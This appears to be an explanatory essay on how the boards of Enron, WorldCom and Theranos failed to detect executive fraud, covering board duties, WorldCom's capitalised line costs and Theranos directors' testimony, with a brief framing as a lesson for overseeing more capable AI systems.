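# Board oversight failures at Enron, WorldCom and Theranos, and what they teach about detecting deception by more capable agents

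## How a board oversees a company, and what happened at the three companies

Enron, WorldCom and Theranos were American companies that collapsed after their executives had deceived investors: Enron in 2001, WorldCom in 2002, and Theranos between 2015 and 2018. Each had a board of directors with the legal power to question those executives and, at least on paper, to dismiss them, but none of the boards stopped the deception in time. The directors met a few times a year and got most of their information from the executives they had to supervise, who understood the business far better than they did. These well-documented failures are relevant to AI oversight because people who try to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves face a version of the same difficulty.

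### What a board does

Shareholders own a company and elect a board of directors, usually at a yearly meeting. The board appoints a chief executive to run the company from day to day, but keeps some jobs for itself. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a typical board reviews the company's strategy, chooses and pays its senior executives, evaluates the outside auditor, oversees the financial statements and monitors how the company is doing.

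Most boards include some of the company's own executives. Directors who are not executives of the company are called outside directors, and much of the case for having a board depends on them, because executives can hardly supervise themselves.

Shareholders elect the directors, but in a large public company they seldom choose between rival candidates. A nominating committee of sitting directors draws up a list, commonly with as many names as there are seats, and the shareholders approve it. Enron had such a committee, with four members in 2001. Theranos, a private company, filled its board less formally. Parloff (2014) reported in *A singular board at Theranos* that nearly all of its outside directors in June 2014 had come to the company through George Shultz, the former Secretary of State. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, also controlled a majority of the shareholder votes,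 so the directors who could in principle dismiss her needed her consent to keep their seats.

State law imposes duties on directors. The duty of care requires them to be diligent and prudent: to read the papers, turn up and ask. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. (Some courts add a duty of obedience, which means staying within the powers that the company's charter and the law allow.)

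The business judgment rule gives directors considerable protection from liability. Judges in most states will not second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, unless there is evidence of fraud, gross negligence or other misconduct. If directors study a proposed acquisition and approve it honestly, a court will normally not hold them liable even if the acquisition ruins the company. Defenders of the rule usually argue that judges are poor at running companies and that directors who feared liability would refuse every risk. The rule covers only decisions, and courts have separate tests for directors who failed to monitor the company at all. Most states also let a company cover its directors' legal liabilities, and most public companies buy insurance for this, as Enron did.

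### Who checks the accounts

Executives and their staff prepare a company's financial statements. A group of directors called the audit committee oversees those statements and deals with the auditor. At Enron, this committee reviewed the accounting and compliance programmes, approved the financial statements and was the board's main contact with the auditor.

Internal auditors are employees who test the company's own records and controls. They have more access than any outsider, but they report to superiors within the company. WorldCom's internal auditors reported in part to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was directing the fraud. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) recounts how they persisted despite Sullivan's discouragement and exposed the fraud in the spring of 2002. At Enron, the outside audit firm, Arthur Andersen, also provided internal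 audit and consulting services, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations faulted the board for allowing it.

The outside auditor is an independent accounting firm that examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. Arthur Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom. The auditor's staff test samples of transactions rather than rechecking every one, read contracts, confirm balances with banks and customers, and ask managers to explain anything that looks odd. If they are satisfied, the firm signs an unqualified, or "clean", opinion.

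A clean opinion is the auditor's judgement that the financial statements present the company's position and results fairly, in all material respects, under generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules. "Material" means large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Auditing standards require the firm to plan its work to catch material misstatements, whether from error or fraud. But the auditor does not certify that the business is sound, that the shares are worth buying, or that nobody in the company is stealing.

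Following the accounting rules also doesn't settle whether the accounts are fair. A federal appeals court held in 1969 that compliance is evidence of good faith but not conclusive, and that the "critical test" is whether the statements as a whole fairly present the company's position. This distinction matters for Enron because its executives built transactions around particular rules.

Auditors also have an awkward relationship with their clients, because the companies they examine pay them. In July 2002 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that audit committees, not executives, hire and fire the outside auditor. Congress included that principle in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later that month, too late for Enron or WorldCom. Theranos, as a private company, did not have to publish audited accounts. Because it sold blood tests, government inspection of its laboratories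 was arguably the more relevant outside check.

### How information reaches the directors

Bad news in a company usually starts with the staff who record transactions. It passes to the controller, who heads the accounting staff, then to the chief financial officer, the chief executive, and finally the directors, who receive it mostly as slides and summary papers. Everyone along the way leaves things out, most of them innocently, because no director could read everything a large company produces. But this filtering also lets an executive keep a fact from the board without forging a document.

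At WorldCom, reporting failed at the lower levels of the company. Staff in several accounting groups knew or suspected that the figures were wrong, but believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. Beresford and colleagues found that none of them took effective action to expose the practices until the spring of 2002.

The board's role is easiest to see at Enron, where Senate staff interviewed 13 past and present directors. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the full board normally met five times a year, generally for one to two hours, with special meetings when needed. The full board therefore spent about five to ten hours a year in regular meetings, at a company that reported $100 billion in revenue for 2000. Committees met the day before, also for one to two hours each, and directors typically sat on three.

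Executives had a hand in nearly every step:

- Before a committee met, its chairman usually telephoned management to work out the agenda.
- Management then sent the directors the agenda and briefing papers, which they spent anywhere from two hours to two days reading.
- Management gave most of the presentations. The Finance Committee generally heard from Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, and a few of his colleagues.
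- Each committee chairman summarised the committee's work for the full board, and the corporate secretary circulated draft minutes to management as well as to the directors.

The directors said they had very little contact between meetings, either with one another or with staff at Enron or Andersen, until Enron was in serious trouble in October 2001. They had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers in a company of more than 20,000 employees.

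Directors did get some information from outside management. Andersen's partners made regular presentations to the audit committee, which offered them time without executives in the room. The full board did not regularly meet without management, and most directors heard Andersen's views second-hand from the committee's chairman. Directors could also read the newspapers, and the law gives them broad rights to inspect a company's records. Executives therefore controlled most of the information that directors received without asking, but had much less control over what directors could have asked for. Much of the later argument about all three boards concerns that difference.

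### The three collapses

Enron, a Houston company, began in pipelines and power plants and became a trader of contracts for gas, electricity and other commodities. By late 2001 it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. The criminal cases centred on Kenneth Lay, the chairman and long-time chief executive; Jeffrey Skilling, who briefly succeeded him as chief executive; and Fastow. Much of the deception relied on special purpose entities, which are separate legal entities set up for a narrow purpose. Their debts and losses may stay out of the sponsoring company's accounts. Enron declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, and the following April it disclosed that it might have to write down its assets by as much as $24 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recorded that thousands of employees lost their jobs and a significant part of their retirement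 savings.

WorldCom carried telephone calls and data, and had grown by buying other companies, notably MCI, a firm more than two and a half times its size, in 1998. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, promised Wall Street double-digit growth. When the business fell short, Sullivan and the controller, David Myers, had staff make false accounting entries, mainly to reduce the reported line costs, the amounts WorldCom paid to carry calls and data. The company disclosed the first $3.9 billion of these entries on 25 June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy within a month. Beresford and colleagues put the total of false or unsupported entries at more than $9 billion. WorldCom also wrote off about $80 billion of the stated value of its assets, but that figure does not measure the size of the fraud.

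Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. The company claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, misled investors about what the technology could do. Investors once valued the company at $9 billion. It raised $945 million according to *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison early* (Duffy and Gold, 2026), or more than $700 million according to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea*. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing its doubts in October 2015, and the company dissolved in September 2018. A court ordered Holmes and Balwani to repay $452,047,268 to 12 investors.

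Prosecutors brought criminal charges against executives and against one audit firm. They charged no outside director at any of the three companies.

| Defendant | Outcome | Original sentence | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Lay (Enron) | Guilty verdict, 2006 | None | Died in July 2006, before sentencing; a judge then vacated the conviction |
| Jeffrey Skilling (Enron) | Guilty verdict, 2006 | 24 years 4 months | Supreme Court rejected one of the prosecution's legal theories in 2010; new sentence of 14 years in 2013; left custody in 2019 |
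| Andrew Fastow (Enron) | Guilty plea, 2004 | 6 years | Left custody in 2011 |
| Arthur Andersen (Enron's auditor) | Guilty verdict for obstructing justice, 2002 | Fine and probation | Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, when the firm had all but ceased to exist |
| Bernard Ebbers (WorldCom) | Guilty verdict, 2005 | 25 years | Early release on health grounds in December 2019; died in February 2020 |
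| Scott Sullivan (WorldCom) | Guilty plea, 2004 | 5 years | Testified against Ebbers before his own sentencing |
| Elizabeth Holmes (Theranos) | Guilty verdict on 4 counts, 2022 | 11 years 3 months | Appeal failed in 2025; sentence cut to 10 years 3 months in March 2026; still in prison |
| Ramesh Balwani (Theranos) | Guilty verdict on 12 counts, 2022 | 12 years 11 months | Appeal failed in 2025; still in prison |

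Courts threw out the convictions of Lay and Andersen without finding either innocent. The judge vacated Lay's because he had died before he could appeal, and the Supreme Court reversed Andersen's because the jury instructions were faulty.

Holmes's case is ongoing, and her sentence has been cut by a year under a change in the federal sentencing guidelines that helps first-time offenders who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". Judge Edward Davila decided that this phrase refers to hardship for particular victims, not to the total sum lost, as the extracts in Reason's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) show. The investors in the funding rounds at issue had all declared in writing that they could afford to lose everything they put in, whereas Enron's employees had their pensions in the company and could not afford such a loss.

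The Daily Beast also lists a two-year reduction in July 2023, apparently by mistake. KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes on track for early release from her 11-year prison sentence* explained at the time that Holmes's projected release date had moved because of the ordinary credit federal prisoners earn for good conduct, and that her sentence had not changed. She is now due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 and to complete her sentence on 22 February 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house*. Her request to President Trump for a shorter sentence was still pending on 10 October 2026, when OK! published *What Is Elizabeth Holmes Doing Now?*

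### Who sat on the boards

One might guess that these boards failed because the directors did not understand what they were looking at. For Enron that guess is hard to sustain. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. Another member, Lord Wakeham, also had formal training in accounting. A commission on audit committees had recommended in 2000 that each committee include at least one person with accounting or financial expertise, and Enron comfortably passed that test. Of the committee's six members in 2001, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations picked out only one, the physician John Mendelsohn, as having limited familiarity with complex accounting. (It had separate doubts about the directors' independence, because several had financial ties to the company.)

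Theranos fits the guess much better. Parloff wrote in June 2014 that, in terms of public service, it had perhaps "the most illustrious board in U.S. corporate history". Besides Shultz, then 93, the outside directors included Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of Defense William Perry, two former senators, a retired admiral, a retired Marine general and two former chief executives, one from banking and one from engineering. One of the senators, Bill Frist, had been a heart-transplant surgeon, and Shultz had served on the board of a drug company. None of these directors had made a career in laboratory testing, Theranos's only business.

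WorldCom's directors had a different weakness. Beresford and colleagues concluded that the directors were so passive, and relied so heavily on Ebbers and Sullivan, that they had little chance of discovering the fraud. They also concluded that the directors did not know of the fraud and had received no information that should have alerted them.

Ignorance of the subject, then, cannot be the whole explanation. But Enron does not show that expertise is useless, because these companies are famous for their boards' failures, and a board that quietly stopped a fraud would not be on the list. Expertise did change what a director could do alone. Jaedicke could judge whether an accounting explanation made sense, while a Theranos director who doubted the blood tests would have needed someone else to check them.

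## The investigation of WorldCom's board

On 21 July 2002, the day WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, its board appointed a special committee to find out how the fraud had happened. The committee's three members joined the board only after the fraud came out. Their lawyers and accountants reviewed nearly two million pages of documents and interviewed 13 former directors and about 122 current and former employees.

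But they could not question the people who ran the fraud. Ebbers and Sullivan declined to talk. Federal prosecutors, who were building their own cases, asked the committee not to interview Myers, the controller; Buford Yates, who ran general accounting at headquarters; or Mark Abide, who kept the company's property records. Two accountants from Yates's group, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, could discuss only procedures. Arthur Andersen's staff refused to speak at all. The committee had no power to compel testimony, and its witnesses were not under oath.

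Beresford and colleagues' findings are therefore well supported where they rely on e-mails and accounting entries, but less so on what Ebbers knew. Sullivan told a director in June 2002 that Ebbers had known the size of the largest false entries to within $100 million, but the committee found no direct evidence of this. Its finding that the outside directors knew nothing also depends partly on their own statements. It has some support from the fact that one member of the audit committee bought a substantial amount of WorldCom stock the day after Ebbers resigned. Someone who knew that the accounts were false would probably not have done so.

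The committee's members also wanted the company to survive. One of them, Nicholas Katzenbach, told senators that the old WorldCom no longer existed and that punishing its successor would hurt innocent employees (*Written Statement of Nicholas deB. Katzenbach*, 2003). Blaming people who had already left helped that argument. The committee's account could still be right, and the committee also criticized the old board harshly.

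### Two ways to lower line costs

WorldCom paid other companies to carry many of its calls partly over their networks, and these line costs made up about half of its expenses. Executives and Wall Street analysts tracked line costs as a share of revenue. WorldCom kept reporting that share as about 42 per cent, when it was typically over 50 per cent.

Sullivan and Myers' first method of hiding the difference involved accruals. Other carriers' bills often arrived months late, so each month WorldCom had to estimate what it owed and count that as an expense immediately. The estimate stayed on the books as a liability, called an accrual, until the bill came. If WorldCom set aside $100 million and later learned that it needed only $92 million, it was supposed to "release" the spare $8 million, which reduced the current quarter's line costs and raised its profit by that amount. A release was proper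 if the estimate had been too high.

In 1999 and 2000, WorldCom's finance executives improperly released about $3.3 billion in accruals. In some cases, nobody had checked whether the accrual was too large. In others, staff had known of a surplus for a while and saved it for a bad quarter, or the executives took money set aside for something else, such as tax. Headquarters ordered the releases in the weeks after a quarter had ended. For one release of $239 million, the only support on file was a Post-it note with the amount written on it. The next quarter, a manager named Timothy Schneberger refused to release $370 million and would not give out the account number. Vinson got the number from a junior analyst in Schneberger's group, and the entry was made.

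By the end of 2000, WorldCom had few large accruals left. Its real costs were still rising, because it had signed long leases for network capacity that its customers were not using. Sullivan then began to capitalise costs, which means recording them as assets. A company may properly capitalise a cable and spread its cost over the years it will be used. Fees for calls that another carrier has already carried are running costs, which the company must count in full at once. Between the first quarter of 2001 and the first quarter of 2002, Sullivan had staff move $3.5 billion of line costs into asset accounts.

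A manager had suggested something similar in July 2000. Myers and Yates turned him down because they found no support for it in the accounting rules, but nine months later they helped Sullivan do it. Sullivan later argued that WorldCom had leased the capacity for future customers and should record the cost when those customers brought in revenue. Andersen, its successor KPMG and the committee's accountants rejected this argument, and Beresford and colleagues wrote that it was not even a close call.

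The second quarter of 2001 shows how much one entry could do. On 17 July, after the quarter had closed, Vinson moved $560 million of line costs into an account for construction projects. Without that entry WorldCom would have reported a loss before tax of $401 million. With it, the company reported a profit:

−$401 million + $560 million = $159 million

Vinson also moved $50 million of line costs into another category of expense, which left profit unchanged but lowered the ratio of line costs to revenue. Together the two entries cut reported line costs from $4.34 billion to $3.73 billion, and the ratio from about 49 per cent to 42. (The sum above corrects only for the capitalised costs, not for WorldCom's other false entries.) Capitalisation turned losses into profits in the fourth quarter of 2001 and the first quarter of 2002 as well.

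### What the directors saw

Sullivan's entries were meant to hold line costs near 42 per cent of revenue, so a director who looked for changes between quarters, as readers of accounts usually do, would have found nothing unusual. The steadiness was rather suspicious in an industry where prices and demand were fluctuating. The committee called it "a striking coincidence", but it noted that the ratio was not prominent in the board's papers and that even Andersen was reassured by the lack of variation.

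Line costs were one of about ten items on one page of a financial section that ran 15 to 35 pages. Sullivan typically took the directors through about 35 slides in half an hour. He used no notes and could answer any question in detail, which the directors took as a sign of thoroughness and honesty.

Executives also tampered with the figures directors might have used for comparison. Sullivan's slides usually showed actual results alongside the budget, and by September 2001 the false entries had pushed reported line costs well below budget. The budget staff, on instructions from their superiors, then retroactively cut the 2001 line cost budget by $2.7 billion.

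Beresford and colleagues found that the directors had not missed any plain warning, because the information they received was "both false and plausible". But the committee thought that some trends and comparisons with competitors deserved questions. It most closely examined the trend in capital spending, which is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as cables and switches.

Because staff were recording line costs as assets, those costs also inflated reported capital spending. Meanwhile the directors had asked for capital spending to come down, and operating managers were cutting it hard. The board saw a much milder decline than the one that was taking place:

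| Quarter | Capital spending reported to the board ($ million) | Actual capital spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2001 | 2,235 | 1,691 |
| Second quarter 2001 | 2,033 | 1,473 |
| Third quarter 2001 | 1,786 | 1,044 |
| Fourth quarter 2001 | 1,785 | 944 |
| First quarter 2002 | about 1,250 | 462 |

Over the four quarters of 2001, reported spending fell by 20 per cent and actual spending by 44 per cent. A director who knew the network managers, and had heard how deeply they were cutting, might have wondered why the slide showed such a small drop.

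The committee admitted that this was "quite speculative", and the experience of Ron Beaumont, the chief operating officer, supports that caution. Beaumont ran the part of the company that did most of the spending. In 2001 he noticed that his own figures did not match the published ones and asked Sullivan why. He never got an explanation he understood, but he trusted Sullivan and did not pursue the matter. A director who asked the same question in a board meeting would probably have got an equally fluent answer. The question would have helped only if the director had then checked the answer with somebody else.

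Beaumont twice prepared slides that could have prompted such questions. One set, for June 2001, showed that ordinary business had produced $48 million of revenue growth so far that quarter, against a projected $230 million. The committee could not establish whether anyone showed it to the board. Another set, for May 2002, listed about half of the year's $4.9 billion capital budget under "Corporate", separate from operations. That half was mostly the disguised line costs, and Sullivan persuaded Beaumont to remove the split.

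### A passive board

Outside directors at WorldCom had almost no contact with the company between meetings. Most had come from businesses that WorldCom had bought, and some felt their role had shrunk when Ebbers took over. He set the agenda and ran the meetings, although Bert Roberts held the title of chairman and drew more than $1 million a year. The outside directors never met on their own before April 2002.

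WorldCom's audit committee met three to five times a year for about an hour each, which was too little time for anyone to understand the company's finances. In 2001 alone, its accounting system recorded more than 13.5 million entries, and the company had never properly merged the accounting departments of the firms it had acquired.

Some directors had doubts but seldom pressed them. In September 2000 Ebbers proposed issuing a separate class of stock for the slow-growing parts of the business. One director, James Allen, compared this to hiding manure in a closet, where it would still smell. The board later approved the plan unanimously. The directors also had a financial reason to care, since eight of the fifteen had each owned more than a million WorldCom shares at some point between 1999 and 2002.

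### The loans to Ebbers

The loans to Ebbers are in some ways better evidence about the board than the accounts, because the directors did not have to detect anything. Ebbers had borrowed heavily from banks to buy businesses for himself, including a cattle ranch of about 500,000 acres in Canada, and had pledged his WorldCom shares as security. When the share price fell, the banks made margin calls, demanding more security or repayment.

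WorldCom's shares had fallen from $62 in June 1999 to about $30 by 6 September 2000. That day the compensation committee, the directors who set executives' pay, lent Ebbers $50 million of the company's money and gave him a $10 million bonus. The committee did not set an interest rate, a repayment date or security for the loan. It told the full board in mid-November, two days after WorldCom had disclosed the loan to the public, and no director objected.

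WorldCom made more loans to Ebbers and also gave guaranties under which it paid his debts to Bank of America. By the end of April 2002 the total had reached about $408 million, including interest. The compensation committee discussed his finances at 26 meetings in about a year and a half. It also learned that he was spending some of the money, probably between $12 million and $33 million, on his yacht-building company and rice farms, and it accepted his explanation that those businesses would lose their value without the money.

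The directors lent money to Ebbers, the chief executive, because they feared that if he sold his shares, the price would fall and every shareholder would suffer. The price did fall by $2.25 the day after he disclosed one large sale, though other telecommunications shares were falling too. But commercial banks, whose business is making such loans, would not take the risk that WorldCom took. Ebbers also faced ruin whenever the price dropped, which gave him an unusually strong motive to keep it up by any means. Beresford and colleagues thought this was the most serious danger the directors overlooked, and noted that the largest part of the fraud took place while Ebbers was under that pressure.

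In April 2002 the outside directors, angry that Ebbers had stalled over pledging more of his property against the loans, voted unanimously to ask for his resignation. They still did not know about the fraud. The vote showed that they could remove a dominant chief executive, yet they had gone 19 months without seriously confronting him over loans they knew about. A subtle warning in the accounts might not have led them to act sooner. The committee said it could not know whether an active board would have caught the fraud.

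### The examiner and the monitor

Two court-appointed officials also investigated WorldCom, and both were harsher about the board. Dick Thornburgh, the bankruptcy court's examiner, looked partly for claims that the company could bring against insiders and outside firms. In *Statement of Dick Thornburgh, WorldCom Bankruptcy Examiner*, Thornburgh (2003) told senators that directors had approved several acquisitions worth billions of dollars after discussions of 30 minutes or less, without receiving anything in writing about the terms. He said the board also "rubber-stamped" borrowing. WorldCom issued more than $25 billion of debt securities in four years, and Ebbers and Sullivan were the only members of the committee that priced them.

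The examiner, Thornburgh, believed that the audit committee had acted in good faith but had "barely scratched the surface" of the company's accounting. Sullivan had been able to limit and shape the work of the committee and of the internal and outside auditors. Many officers and directors told Thornburgh that they had had doubts at the time, but he found no evidence that any of them had tried to stop or challenge Ebbers or Sullivan.

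The special committee did find a few exceptions. John Sidgmore, an executive and director, fought Ebbers and Sullivan over strategy until they overruled him, and then largely withdrew. Judith Areen threatened to resign in January 2002 because she thought Ebbers was the wrong person to lead the company, but stayed on at his request. The two accounts therefore differ on whether anyone resisted, but not on whether resistance made much difference. Thornburgh said that bad governance did not lead directly to false accounting, but that it allowed the fraud to grow.

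Breeden (2003), the court-appointed monitor, went further in *Restoring Trust*, writing that the old WorldCom had no checks and balances and that Ebbers had enjoyed a "nearly imperial reign". In 2000, WorldCom paid $238 million to keep employees from leaving. The special committee reported that the board was worried about morale after a failed merger, but Breeden called the programme a slush fund that Ebbers used to reward whomever he liked.

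Each of his 78 recommendations was binding unless the court excused the company from it. The full board had to meet at least eight times a year, under a chairman who was not an executive, and every director except the chief executive had to be independent. Directors also had to visit the company's sites outside board meetings, and to meet the chief financial officer without the chief executive. On such a visit, a director might have heard about the real cuts in capital spending. Meeting privately with the chief financial officer would have helped little at WorldCom, because he was directing the fraud.

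All three investigations found that the board was passive, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they were not independent of one another. Breeden was closely involved in the special committee's work, and Thornburgh coordinated with both. Breeden's claim that there were no checks at all is too strong, since WorldCom's own internal auditors exposed the fraud.

### Why staff who knew stayed silent

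Breeden estimated that fewer than 100 people were involved in the fraud, at a company that still had more than 55,000 employees. That is still a lot of people to keep a secret. Every time the general accounting group reclassified line costs as assets, employees in other groups had to adjust their records to match. By the second quarter of 2001, Sanjeev Sethi, who reported on capital spending, had worked out where the new assets were coming from.

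Some employees refused to take part. Brian Higgins, who worked for Sethi, would not spread the fourth-quarter entry across the company's lines of business, so Sethi did it himself. Early in 2002 Normand refused to ask a subordinate to record the next entry, and Abide refused to let his group do it. Vinson recorded it two weeks later. When Yates then received a spending report that left out the $818 million involved, he e-mailed Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" After each refusal someone else did the work, and nobody took the matter to the audit committee.

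The staff had reason to fear for their jobs. WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi, and Sethi worried that losing his job would endanger his immigration status. Yates reportedly threatened to throw one employee out of the window if he showed certain numbers to the auditors. Others trusted Sullivan, whom a trade magazine had honoured as one of the country's best finance chiefs, and assumed that he had found a loophole. Executives also kept each group's figures separate, which let them tell anyone who questioned an entry that it made sense for the company as a whole.

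Staff had few places to take a complaint. The committee learned of only two employees who had complained to the human resources department about accounting ethics. The department acted on neither complaint, and both employees left soon afterwards. Internal audit reported largely to Sullivan, and staff had no established way to reach the outside directors. Beresford and colleagues thought the loans made matters worse, because employees were unlikely to complain about Ebbers to a board that was using shareholders' money to rescue him.

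The people who gave these explanations had good reason to present themselves as frightened rather than complicit, and the committee warned that self-interest or hindsight might have influenced what people said in its interviews. But e-mails from 2001 and 2002 record some of the refusals and the worry, so the staff did not invent all of it later.

### How the internal auditors found the entries

Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, ran a department that seemed poorly placed to catch her own boss. Until 2002 it mostly studied the efficiency of operations and left the financial statements to Andersen. It had one auditor for every 3,111 employees, against one for every 1,639 at comparable companies. When it began a review of line costs in July 2001, Myers had the employee who controlled access to the accounting system lock it out of the area where headquarters made its adjustments. (After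 the scandal, according to Katzenbach, the company made internal audit report directly to the audit committee.)

Her team came close to finding the fraud in December 2001, during an audit of capital spending. The team received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion to "Corporate", about a third of the company's capital spending for the first three quarters. Glyn Smith, one of the audit managers, asked what the money was for. The committee never established what answer he got. In the final audit report the figure was $174 million, which according to a footnote excluded "line costs", among other things. But the auditors were studying spending in the field and treated the chart as background. One employee added that the department did not want to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

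Cooper returned to the subject in May 2002, earlier than planned. Witnesses gave the committee conflicting reasons, and one possibility is that Sullivan had made her suspicious by screaming at her over a different audit. On 29 May Sethi told her team that "prepaid capacity", about $800 million a quarter, explained part of a gap between two spending reports. He said he did not understand the term, although he knew much more than he admitted. Sullivan told Cooper that it meant capitalised line costs and asked her to wait until the third quarter, but she carried on. By then he planned to have written off the inflated assets in a reorganisation, which would have made the evidence much harder to notice.

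Gene Morse, a manager on Cooper's team, gained access to the computerised journal, which records individual accounting entries. Management had repeatedly refused to give Andersen this access. Morse found the first false entry quickly because it was a very large, round sum. Robert Pierson, who worked for Beaumont, had found similar entries that spring within minutes of getting full access to the system, but he was not sure what they meant and did not know that the accounting was improper. Cooper and Smith knew what to ask next, and on 17 June they asked Vinson, then Yates, then Myers for supporting documents. Myers admitted that he had none and said he would not create any.

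Cooper had already taken the matter to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, and to Farrell Malone, the partner in charge at KPMG. Both encouraged her to continue. When Sullivan asked for a few more days before the audit committee heard about it, Bobbitt refused.

At the meeting on 20 June, Sullivan defended the entries in person. Some of the directors who were not accountants found his reasoning plausible, and some thought KPMG did not understand the industry. They gave him until the following Monday to write a defence, and he submitted two pages with no calculations to support the amounts. Malone did not change his position, and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts by telephone. The company asked Sullivan to resign, and when he did not, the board fired him.

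## Testimony by Theranos's directors

No official body seems to have published an investigation of Theranos's board like those into Enron's and WorldCom's. Lawyers gathered most of the evidence about what its directors knew while trying to prove something else.

George Shultz and Gary Roughead, a retired admiral, testified under oath in depositions in the spring of 2017. The hedge fund Partner Fund Management was suing Theranos in Delaware, claiming that executives had misrepresented the company to raise $96 million. The fund wanted evidence against the executives, and the two sides settled before anyone could test the directors' answers in court. The court released only excerpts, which a Theranos spokeswoman described to Bloomberg as "a misleading version of the record".

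James Mattis, the retired Marine general, testified at Holmes's criminal trial in September 2021. Prosecutors had to prove that Holmes had lied, so they wanted to know what she had told him. The jury did not have to decide whether he should have asked her more questions.

The facts about the company itself are better established. *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023) presents the prosecution's side of Holmes's appeal and cites the trial record for almost every claim. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025) gives the appeals court's shorter account, which largely agrees with the brief. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought civil charges against Holmes and Theranos in March 2018, and both settled without admitting or denying them.

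### What Holmes and Balwani told investors

Holmes and Balwani claimed that a small machine of Theranos's own design could run nearly any blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. Theranos built a small machine, the Edison, and used it to test patients' blood from late 2013 until some time before July 2015. It never used the Edison's more ambitious successor, the miniLab, to test patients' blood.

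The table compares their main claims with the facts in the prosecutors' brief and in the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018).

| Subject | What investors heard | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tests | The device could run more than a thousand | It never ran more than 12 kinds for patients |
| Other companies' machines | Theranos used only its own analysers | Commercial analysers, some of them modified, ran the vast majority of patients' tests |
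| Past revenue | More than $200 million from military and drug-company projects | About $290,000 from military bodies and $9.6 million from drug companies |
| Revenue in 2014 | A forecast of $140 million, made late that year | $150,000 according to the prosecutors; a little over $100,000 according to the SEC |
| Military use | Medical helicopters and battlefields in Afghanistan and Iraq | The military never got past initial testing |
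| Drug companies | Pfizer and others had validated the device | Theranos wrote the reports, and Holmes added the companies' logos |
| Walgreens, the pharmacy chain | Testing in 900 stores in 2015 | Walgreens had cut its goal from 500 stores to 200 |

Some of these claims had a small basis in fact. Theranos had developed about 300 tests for small samples, according to Nguyen, though only 12 ever ran on the Edison. A US military base received a few devices for evaluation, and one device briefly flew on a helicopter in Africa. Someone who knew only these facts might have thought Holmes was exaggerating her claims rather than making them up.

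Theranos staff faked demonstrations for visitors by putting them in a room with an Edison or a miniLab and letting them believe it was testing their blood. The machine was running a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' equipment. Walgreens executives got one of these demonstrations in August 2013, a month before the chain began offering Theranos's tests. When that service started, Theranos had not validated any test for patients on any version of its device.

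### What the directors said under oath

Shultz testified that he had believed what Holmes said about the technology. When asked about the allegations that Theranos was relying on other companies' machines, he answered, "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me."

Roughead knew rather more. He testified that Theranos sometimes used commercial analysers, but said that he had not known how extensively until he read about it in the press. Even then he did not go to Holmes and ask her directly whether her system worked. (Axios (2017) reported that both men had believed Theranos used its own technology for every test. Roughead's words, as Bloomberg quoted them, do not support that.)

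Both men had a reason to say that Holmes had deceived them. Their testimony that they had never asked her about it is fairly credible, though, because it made them look careless.

Mattis met Holmes in about 2011, while he was still in uniform, and joined the board in 2013 after he retired. Theranos paid him $150,000 a year and gave him stock options, and he invested about $85,000 of his savings. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Defense Chief Trusted Holmes, Says He Was Misled on Theranos* (2021) reported that Holmes was Mattis's "sole source" of information when he decided to invest. He also told the court that she was his only source of information about the devices.

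At James Mattis's first board meeting, in October 2013, Holmes said that the Edison could run more than 2,000 tests, and more accurately than conventional laboratories. She added that ten of the fifteen largest drug companies had "comprehensively validated" Theranos. This impressed Mattis because it meant he was not relying on Holmes's word alone, according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*, but Holmes was also his only source for the validation. He said that if he had known Theranos used other companies' machines, it would have "tempered my enthusiasm significantly".

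The claim about military use was different because Mattis could have contradicted it at once if he had heard Holmes make it to investors. He had overseen American forces in the Middle East until March 2013 and knew they had never used the device there. A director with the right expertise can still miss a lie that an executive tells to somebody else.

On 15 October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. Mattis at first thought that the technology was sound and that the company needed to protect its reputation. By early 2016 he had serious doubts, and he told the jury that he could not understand why such basic matters were surprising the board. He lost more faith when credible tests by outsiders never began, but he could not say exactly when he stopped believing Holmes. He left the board in late 2016, as he was about to become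 Secretary of Defense.

After the *Journal*'s article, one director, the former Wells Fargo chief executive Richard Kovacevich, wrote to Holmes and the rest of the board to ask whether the Edison was running the blood tests. Holmes replied that Theranos was moving from a "traditional laboratory framework" to an "FDA framework", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices. In fact, Theranos had stopped using the Edison altogether. Her reply was vague enough that a persistent director would have asked again.

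### Checks that a layman could have ordered

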